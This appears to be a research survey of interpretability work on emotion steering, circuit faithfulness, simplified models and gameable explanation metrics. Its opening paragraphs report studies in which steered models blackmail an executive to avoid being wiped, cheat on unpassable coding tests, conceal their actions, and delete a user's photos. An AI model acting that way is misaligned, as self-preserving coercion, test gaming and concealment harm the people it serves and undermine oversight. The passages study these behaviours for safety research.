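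Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with their emotion directions and found that the "desperate" direction clearly affects its behaviour. In one test, the model could blackmail a company's technology chief who was about to have it wiped. It did so in 72% of trials when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" direction and in none when they subtracted it. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model's rate of cheating was about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" and 70% with strong steering towards it.

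The "desperate" direction may still not represent desperation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left, and that the emotion directions pick these up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with an emotion direction would then change behaviour because the direction is a proxy for a situation. Peiris notes that the model cheated without sounding desperate when steered towards "desperate", but cheated and sounded agitated when steered against "calm". This fits Peiris's explanation, but desperation could also influence a decision without showing in the wording. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on episodes in which a later Claude model concealed what it was doing. If the probes stayed inactive there, monitoring emotions would miss some dangerous behaviour.

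The interventions on pain gave mixed results. Tagliabue and colleagues let a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B either press a button that deletes the user's poems and photos of their children or flip a switch connected to nothing. Without steering, it never chose to delete them, but it did so 13% of the time when steered with a random direction, 59% with a sadness direction and 75% with the pain direction. When the other button turned on a lamp, the pain direction had a larger effect than the sadness direction (83% against 10%), so the effect is at least partly specific to pain.

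However, the steered model's behavior did not seem to be an attempt to escape anything. It pressed a button described as relieving its pain, which carried no penalty, 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The researchers therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm.

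There is also little sign that the models normally rely on this direction. Users' insults activated it without any steering, but the model never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices after such conversations. Removing the direction had no visible effect on the replies of 24 of the 25 models. The researchers point out that those models weren't expressing distress before the removal, so it had little to change.

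### How text can contain a map

Barenholtz treats word associations as a possible alternative to a model of the world, but they might be how a language model acquires one. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives circles, timelines and maps mathematically from how often words appear together.

They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word. Each entry is approximately

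log( P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) ),

which is high when words *i* and *j* appear near each other more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that common word-vector algorithms learn the strongest patterns in this table, known as its top eigenvectors.

For the months, the entries depend mainly on how far apart two months are. January, for example, appears with February more than with July. If the entries depend only on that gap, moving every month forward by one leaves the table unchanged, and its eigenvectors are waves. Apart from a constant, the slowest waves are cos(2π*t*/12) and sin(2π*t*/12), where *t* is the month number. Using these two values as coordinates puts the twelve months in order around a circle.

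Years don't repeat, so the slowest wave runs from one end of the timeline to the other, and a linear probe can estimate the date from it. Adding faster waves makes the estimate more precise. For places, the strongest patterns change slowly across the map. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models.

The circle of months doesn't depend on the months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the month-with-month entries from the table, the months' word vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out May, which is also a verb.) Many other words carry seasonal information. "Ski" appears more with December and "beach" with August, so the time of year affects thousands of entries, and removing 144 of them makes little difference.

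The theory explains why static vectors and language models can have similar maps, but the proof covers only word vectors. A language model can also adapt to context. For example, the months form a better circle in the later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### Learned from text and about the world

On this account, a model can learn from word associations and still represent the world. "Ski" appears with "December" because of the weather in December. The text reflects the seasons, and an algorithm that compresses the text can recover their order. A text-only language model can learn geography only from text, so a map's origin in text can't count against it.

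A more important test is how the representation behaves when the usual associations are misleading. Suppose a prompt describes an invented village called New Delhi, two hours' drive north of Madrid. If the model's activations place the village in Spain and the model gives sensible directions from there, it can map places that the corpus never described. If the activations place it in India, the probe is picking up the name's associations in the corpus. A static vector for "Delhi" would fail this test because it can't change with the description. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind, with items whose described place or date conflicts with what their names suggest.

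A model can represent pain without being in pain, just as it can represent where Paris is without being there. Word associations may well be enough to give a model a concept of pain, but correctly classifying sentences about pain gives no evidence about whether the model is in pain. Tagliabue and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that steering might make the model play a character in pain, or that the direction might be a concept the model uses to track its own pain, which would still be different from the pain itself.

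## Circuits and simplified models outside the prompts that produced them

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Researchers looking for a circuit try to avoid this problem by changing parts of the model and checking whether its answer changes. But they do this on a chosen set of prompts, usually sentences generated from a few templates, and a circuit that explains the model's behavior on those prompts well may not explain how the model does the task in general.

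One of the most studied circuits chooses between two names in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how.

### How the name-choosing circuit works

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

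1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Three main groups of attention heads carry out these steps:

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They look back to the first "John" and pass on the information that this name is a repeat.
- *S-inhibition heads* act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the next word. They collect the information from the second "John" and steer the next group of heads away from that name. (The S stands for "subject", the person who gives the drink.)
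- *Name mover heads* also act at the end. They copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and because of the inhibition this is usually "Mary".

The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. It also includes heads that detect the repetition in another way, heads that lower the probability of the right name, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers.

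The researchers found these heads using *path patching*. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced what one head sends to one destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that connection mattered. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names.

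They measured the preference as a *logit difference*, the logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John". It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of the prompts.

### Scoring a circuit

To test whether 26 heads are enough, the researchers disabled all the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. The circuit also specifies the words at which each head acts. For example, it includes a duplicate token head only at the second "John", so the test also replaces that head's output with an average at all the other words.

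*Faithfulness* compares what is left with the full model:

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference.

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model on average. The name-choosing circuit scored 0.87. Some newer work, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), first subtracts the fully ablated model's result from both the circuit's result and the full model's result, so that a circuit that contributes nothing scores 0.

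Wang and colleagues knew that a high score doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backups took over. They therefore also checked whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model had the same effect. It did for randomly chosen heads, but a targeted search found groups of heads for which the two results differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. They reported that the circuit had failed this test.

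A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score changed when researchers ablated connections instead of whole components, or used activations from single sentences instead of averages. The score rose as they included more sentences in the average. The paper concludes that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation method.

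### When both names occur twice

The three-step algorithm works only when exactly one name is repeated. To confuse the model, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" and not from the longer prompt.

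The researchers had used their knowledge of the circuit to design these prompts, and the model did perform worse on them, which supports their account. But a model that discarded both names would have no basis for choosing between them and would presumably be wrong about half the time. The researchers said they did not fully understand how the model handles these prompts, and did not run the circuit itself on them.

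Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 prompts in which "Mary" occurs twice, because "Mary was happy" comes before John gives the drink, and another 200 in which it occurs three times.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
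| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

They report that the model still prefers the right name about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. This figure appears to be converted from the average logit difference, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.118) is 0.89, rather than counted from correct answers. The share of prompts the model gets right could differ somewhat, but the model clearly does much better than the algorithm allows.

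The circuit performed even better. On the prompts with three Marys, an algorithm that discards the most repeated name would output "John", but the circuit favored "Mary" as strongly as it did on the original prompts.

A ratio can become extreme just because its denominator is small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that this explains most of the extremely poor scores on individual prompts, which tend to occur where the model itself barely prefers the right answer. Small denominators don't explain the scores that Nainani and colleagues reported, because the gap between circuit and model also grew in absolute terms, from 0.37 on the original prompts to 1.95 on those with three Marys.

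### How the ablation points to the right answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way the test disables the rest of the model. With "Mary" twice, it works like this:

1. In the full model, both names are repeats. The duplicate token heads respond at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The circuit contains these heads only at the second "John", since that was the only repeat in the original prompts. The test replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which deletes the information that "Mary" is a repeat.
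3. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a repeat signal only for "John" and suppress only that name.
4. The name movers copy "Mary", which is correct.

The attention of individual heads fits this account. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gave "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". A duplicate token head and two other heads that detect repetition changed in the same direction.

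The circuit's high scores on the new prompts therefore come from the measuring procedure. The original prompts could not have revealed this, because they contain no second repeat for the ablation to delete. They also had only one repeated name, so it was easy to say which name the circuit should read from. On the new prompts, someone has to choose between two repeated names, and choosing the giver nearly supplies the answer.

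Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favoured the second "John" even in the full model. This may be part of why the model usually gets these prompts right without the ablation.

### The same heads with a different algorithm

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They restored some of the connections that the original circuit had left out, and the ones from the extra Marys brought it closest to the model. The new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original but 120 and 130 connections instead of 110, so 92% and 85% of their connections come from the original. Their faithfulness is 0.765 and 0.778, which is lower than the original circuit's score on its own prompts but no longer above 1.

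The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The percentages partly reflect their method, because they built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also repeated the path patching across the whole model and found that the same name movers and S-inhibition heads mattered most, with no important new heads.

This result gives the three-step algorithm much less support. If the model receives a repeat signal for both names, it must use something else to choose between them. Nainani and colleagues found one head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model did better when that name was the right answer. The algorithm does not use name order, and they left fully explaining how the model chooses to later work.

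Both readings are therefore partly right. The list of heads partly explains the task, but the algorithm and the faithfulness score that seemed to support it apply to a corpus of sentences in which only one name is repeated, not to the task as a whole.

The significance of the shared heads also depends on how often the same components appear in circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their circuits contained attention heads and *MLP blocks*, the groups of neurons that process each word between attention steps. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on how they found the circuits. If tasks as different as addition and multiple-choice science questions use many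 of the same components, it isn't surprising that two versions of one sentence do too.

This applies less directly to the name-choosing circuit, which contains only attention heads, because most of the shared components were MLP blocks. But in the model that Li and Subramani examined closely, the few attention heads shared by all the tasks had general-purpose roles.

Circuits of individual neurons had the opposite problem, in that they were specific to a task but varied across its examples. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Researchers will therefore tend to find that a circuit carries over to new prompts if they compare heads, but not if they compare neurons.

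### Different circuits for different templates

In 2026, several groups asked whether a model has a single circuit for a task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. They then measured the *overlap* between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

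In GPT-2 small and the similarly small Pythia-160M, circuits for three tasks depended on the prompt template. The tasks were choosing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The clearest case was verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups.

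People can phrase a task in any number of ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for it "may be an unattainable goal". They also doubt that developers can reliably control a model by editing such a circuit. In one example, they took a circuit from one prompt and applied it to another. The circuit should have encouraged a plural verb, but the model then favoured a singular one.

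The researchers hoped that training models to have very few connections might force them to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates did rise in sparser models, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, by a comparable amount for one of the tasks. Each component may simply have served more functions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found a similar dependence using a different method, which traces what causes each head to attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a name formed two clusters based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, based on wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

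Their method also shows what information a head receives. When the right answer is the second name in the pair, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". This signal causes one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified to attend to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name, the same name mover relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

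A language model wrote the labels from examples of text where each signal was strong, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their label fitted better than chance. But the clusters don't depend on the labels. Together, the clusters and the effect of name order that Nainani and colleagues saw suggest that the model uses the position of the names in a way the three-step algorithm leaves out.

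### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating different circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences of unrelated words in which the first five words are repeated near the end. The model has to predict the word that followed them the first time. They kept the format fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency levels and a mixture. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all.

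The circuits for common and rare words differed, but mostly for reasons unrelated to frequency. Depending on the model, circuits from different frequency levels had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76. Circuits from the same level, extracted from fresh samples of words, had an overlap of only 0.39 to 0.80.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining difference mattered. They started with the connections shared by all conditions and added those found only at one frequency level. Across the five models, the resulting accuracy gain at the other levels was 81% to 97% of the gain at that level. Connections that looked like a specialised mechanism for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

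Such a test might miss real differences, so Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two rules, one for each of two cues. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same test detected the difference in all six.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including ones that the search rejected. In one study, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore seem to work on new prompts because the test restores the rejected connections.

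"One mechanism" is a slight overstatement even for this task. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. The imbalance mostly reversed when they repeated the experiment with verb agreement.

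The two sets of measurements are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the words in a fixed format, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the format. The differences between frequency levels were also far smaller than those between templates. Average overlap within a level exceeded overlap between levels by at most 0.032, so the kind of noise Makou and colleagues found can't easily explain two groups of templates with almost nothing in common.

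The conclusions are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues mainly compared which connections the circuits contain, and Makou and colleagues show that this poorly predicts what the circuits do. Two circuits that share no connections could still carry out the same steps in different parts of the model. To show that templates need different circuits, researchers would have to run each template's circuit on the other templates. The singular-verb example suggests a real difference, but it is only one case.

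### A circuit that carries over

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, ran a test of this kind for verb agreement. They found a circuit in Pythia-1b using one template, "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and its plural, "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The circuit has only 18 neurons and one attention head that carries the subject's number to the place where the model chooses the verb.

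Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number shifted that preference 83% as far as changing the noun itself would have.

On three other templates, including sentences with a relative clause and sentences with nothing between subject and verb, the first figure was 67% to 86% and the second was 78% to 89%. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, they were 73% and 82%. These tests change the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, so they can't produce the shortcut that Nainani and colleagues found, which came from disabling everything outside the circuit.

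This circuit comes much closer to explaining a task than the three-step algorithm does. Yao and colleagues point out that it is not the whole mechanism, because another head and some other neurons also carry information about number. It also failed when they added an adverb to the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues may therefore be right that no circuit covers every phrasing, but one that covers most ordinary phrasings could still be found. They did not study Pythia-1b, so it is also possible that the smaller models depend more on the template.

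### When a format changes the circuit and the accuracy

Different circuits may also mean that a model can do the task in one format but not another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. They then compared each language's set of neurons with the set for numerals.

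| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the neurons for numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The models did best in the format whose neurons overlapped most with those for numerals. Within a format, models that reused more of the numeral neurons also tended to be more accurate. The pattern also held for individual problems. In English, the median correlation across models between the neurons' contribution and a correct answer was 0.38.

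When the neurons contributed little, the model's answer was almost always wrong, but when they contributed a lot, it could be right or wrong. In one Llama model, uncertainty about the next token predicted correct answers about as well as the neurons did for English problems (explaining 11.9% of the variation, against 11.0%) and much better for Spanish ones (20.4% against 5.3%). The researchers say they can't yet explain why the overlap predicts accuracy.

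Overlap predicts performance here, whereas Makou and colleagues found that it hardly matters. All except the smallest of their models copied words almost perfectly at every frequency, so there was little variation in performance to predict. In arithmetic, the format often determines whether the model can solve a problem at all. Low overlap between two templates therefore has several possible explanations. The model may have two methods that work equally well, the search may have picked different connections for the same method, or the model may be guessing in one of the templates. Researchers can check for guessing by reporting the model's accuracy on each template.

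### Simplified models of bracket matching

An earlier experiment, reported in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024), showed that a simplified copy of a model can match the model on familiar data but do better or worse than it on new data. The activations inside an attention head have many dimensions, so researchers often reduce them to a few dimensions or clusters and interpret those. In effect, they are interpreting a simplified copy of the model. Friedman and colleagues built such copies and ran them on new data.

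They trained small two-layer models on 200,000 sequences of brackets. Unlike the single-type parentheses described earlier, these brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets. After "([]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")", because "(" is the most recent bracket still open. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket, so the models couldn't succeed by looking at the last few symbols.

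The test sequences differed from the training data to varying degrees:

- *Familiar patterns* had an order of opening and closing brackets that occurred in training, but with different bracket types.
- *New patterns* had an order that didn't occur in training.
- *Deeper nesting* went beyond the 10 levels in the training data.

The models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. They seemed to use a sensible method in which the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is and the second uses this depth to attend to the most recent open bracket.

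An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called a *query*, with a list for each earlier position, called a *key*. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which queries and keys varied most in a sample of training sequences. The second grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. The third, which used no data, left the queries and keys unchanged but gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading some of it over others.

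With just four directions, the copy gave the same answer as the original on nearly all the familiar patterns. On new patterns it often gave a different answer, although the original was still almost always right. The copy made by clustering had the same problem. Someone who studied either copy would have expected the model to generalise worse than it does.

The copy that attended to a single position made the opposite error. It closely matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. At those depths, the original often attended most to the correct bracket but also attended too much to others, and the simplification removed this mistake. Someone who studied this copy would overestimate how well the model generalises, much as someone who studied the isolated name-choosing circuit would overestimate how well GPT-2 handles repeated names.

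The researchers also found that the low-dimensional copies had lost fine detail about nesting depth. The strongest directions encoded rough features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That is often enough to find the right bracket in a simple sequence, but telling a depth of 9 from a depth of 11 takes finer information. A copy with eight directions made many of the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, but it failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original usually succeeded.

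Similar gaps appeared in somewhat larger models that predict the next character of computer code. These models were trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Copies with fewer dimensions matched the original less well in the new languages, especially when the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying a single attention head, which appeared to copy earlier text, reduced the agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

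All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head or layer at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. The researchers suggest that choosing the directions or clusters from more varied data, such as data that includes deeply nested sequences, might help in some cases. But these methods keep whatever varies most, and a model can depend on a feature that varies very little.

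## Scores that rise without better explanations

Researchers can't check an explanation against a model's true reasoning, because that reasoning is what they are trying to find. Instead, they compare explanations using indirect scores calculated on particular inputs. An explanation can therefore score well because of a quirk in the test, much as an isolated circuit can outscore the full model.

### Deleting the highlighted words

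One common kind of explanation highlights the words that supposedly mattered most to a prediction. Suppose a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review. Two standard scores measure how its confidence changes when researchers delete some of the words:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in confidence when they delete the highlighted words. If confidence falls to 40%, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.
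- *Sufficiency* is the change in confidence when they keep only the highlighted words. If confidence is then 60%, the score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

Higher is better for both. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised these scores without improving any explanation. They put a wrapper around the model, with a second classifier that recognises which kind of text has come in:

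1. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the model and returns the model's answer.
2. If the text contains only highlighted words, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in the predicted label.
3. If the highlighted words are missing, it reports 0% confidence in that label.

In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7, although the highlighted words and the prediction for the full review stay the same.

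The trick works because texts with deleted words look different from normal ones. The explanations highlighted a tenth of each text. In a film review, that tenth is a string of fragments, and the other nine tenths have gaps. On film reviews, the second classifier recognised the kind of text and the label 85% to 94% of the time.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Both scores added | With the wrapper |
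|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The two scores can't add up to more than 1, because the confidence on the full text cancels out. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored far higher than any real method without it. The model's performance did not change on the full reviews, but it fell by up to 1.5 points on two of the four other datasets, presumably because the second classifier misclassified some complete texts as altered.

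Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, and it can't affect a comparison of two highlighting methods on the same ordinary model. But an ordinary model may also behave oddly on fragments, so its confidence could drop because the text is unusual and not because the missing words mattered. Some researchers retrain the model on texts with words deleted, so that the fragments resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is no longer the one those researchers wanted to explain.

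### Explanations that give away the answer

Some systems choose a few words or punctuation marks from a text and then classify it from those alone. If researchers train both steps together, the system may develop a code, such as choosing a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classification would be accurate, but the chosen punctuation would not explain why a review is positive or negative.

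*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. A separate evaluator model learns to predict labels from texts with random words masked, then classifies each text from the chosen words. Full stops and commas occur in both kinds of review, so they would hardly help the evaluator.

Hsia and colleagues found a code that passes the evaluation. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and chose the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten words per review and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. The researchers counted the code as detected only if accuracy fell by more than 10%, so the ten-word version went undetected, while a one-word version (61.5%) was detected.

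These words are more meaningful than punctuation, since "superb" is real evidence that a review is positive. But the method never examines how the classifier reached its prediction, so the words can't show what the classifier relied on, though they may explain why people would call the review positive.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more precisely. An explanation *encodes* the label if the choice of inputs reveals something about the label that the values of those inputs don't. In one example, the inputs are three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label copies *a* if *c* is heads and *b* if *c* is tails, with a 10% chance of error. An explanation that shows whichever of *a* and *b* the label copied is encoding, because *c* determined the choice but isn't shown.

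The table gives the evaluator's accuracy and its average log-probability for the correct label, both of which follow from the example's probabilities.

| Inputs shown | Accuracy | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | −0.33 |
| The one the label copied (encoding) | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | 50% | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible log-probability never encodes. This is compatible with Hsia and colleagues' result, which concerns accuracy and AUROC, because the encoding explanation here already has the highest possible accuracy. Its log-probability is below the best possible. However, if each explanation can include only one input, the encoding explanation still scores higher than both alternatives that don't encode.

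Puli and colleagues therefore subtract from the score a penalty for what the choice of inputs reveals about the label. They applied the penalised score to explanations from the language model Llama 3, which judged reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers told Llama to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. The penalised score correctly flagged these explanations as encoding, but it depends on additional trained models that can be wrong.

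### When optimising a score does little harm

From Goodhart's law, we might expect any explanation chosen for its score to be poor. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by searching for the ranking of words with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They measured comprehensiveness by deleting the top word, then the top two words and so on, measured sufficiency by keeping only those words, and averaged each score over all the steps. Their search built each ranking one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at every step.

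On sentences from film reviews, the search reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of five existing methods. Zhou and Shah then tried four scores that the search had not optimised:

- Deleting the top-ranked word changed the model's decision 25.0% of the time. The best method reached 26.4%.
- Changing the decision took deletion of 25.2% of the words on average, fewer than with any other method.
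- The ranking had a correlation of 0.438 with the effect of deleting each word alone, the third-best result. The best method scores a perfect 1 by definition, because it ranks words by that effect.
- The last score measures whether confidence rises steadily as words return to the sentence. The search came fifth, but random rankings came first, and Zhou and Shah concluded that this score is flawed.

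All four scores involve deleting words, so they could share the weaknesses of the original two. A more independent test used models whose reasoning the researchers largely controlled. They replaced the reviews' labels with random ones and added a word or sentence that revealed the new label, such as "terrible" for one and "excellent" for the other, so a model could do well only by using the additions. The search and two existing methods always ranked an inserted word first. In four harder tests, with inserted sentences or small word substitutions, the search was the most precise method once and within 0.08 of the best in the other three.

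The search distorted the score far less than the wrapper did because it could only reorder the words in a sentence (19 on average) and left the model unchanged. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper changed how the model responded to exactly the texts that determine the score. How much optimisation distorts a score therefore depends on what the optimiser can change.

### Labels that fit many features

Researchers also score the short labels that people or language models give to sparse autoencoder features. A *detection score* measures how well a language model can use a label to predict whether the feature is active on a given text.

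In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) points out that a label can score well and still not identify the feature. McCann examined 722 features that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had labelled by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65 on average, which leaves uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

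A detection score can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from others, because it depends only on the label and on when that one feature is active. "Plural nouns" could therefore score well on a hundred features without telling anyone how they differ. In some cases the labellers knew of a difference and recorded it in a note, such as "algebra contexts", but not in the label.

The score is still somewhat sensitive to vague labels, though. McCann's proof covers only features that are active on exactly the same texts. If a feature responds to plural nouns only in algebra, a test that includes recipes should lower the score of the label "plural nouns", for the same reason that intersection over union penalises labels that are too broad for a neuron.

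The 82.1% also reflects where the features came from. Marks and colleagues studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects, a task in which plural nouns matter a lot. A random sample of features would probably have fewer shared labels. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more than these human-written ones, but did not test this. Some overlap may also be unavoidable, because, as *DECODE* (2026) notes, two features can respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible distinction between them.

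McCann proposes a score that compares each feature with similar ones. The judge sees the label and two texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5. This takes roughly 32 times as many judgements as a detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it. Another proposal, which needs fewer judgements, divides the detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label, but adding a meaningless number to each label would easily defeat it.

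The test items can also reveal the answer. In *fuzzing*, a language model is given a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and passages that did not had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read both the label and the passage reached 0.838.

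The language models don't seem to have used this cue. When Chen made the marks equally informative in both kinds of passage, the tested Llama model's score changed by only 0.001. The published comparisons between features may therefore be sound. But anyone who trained a new scorer on these items, or chose one for its accuracy on them, could end up with a scorer that counts marks.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

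Another way to evaluate an explanation is to test whether it helps with a practical task. Marks and colleagues proposed such a task for sparse autoencoders, using SHIFT, a method that removes a classifier's reliance on an unwanted cue.

A linear classifier was trained on activations from Pythia-70M to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier identified the occupation 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

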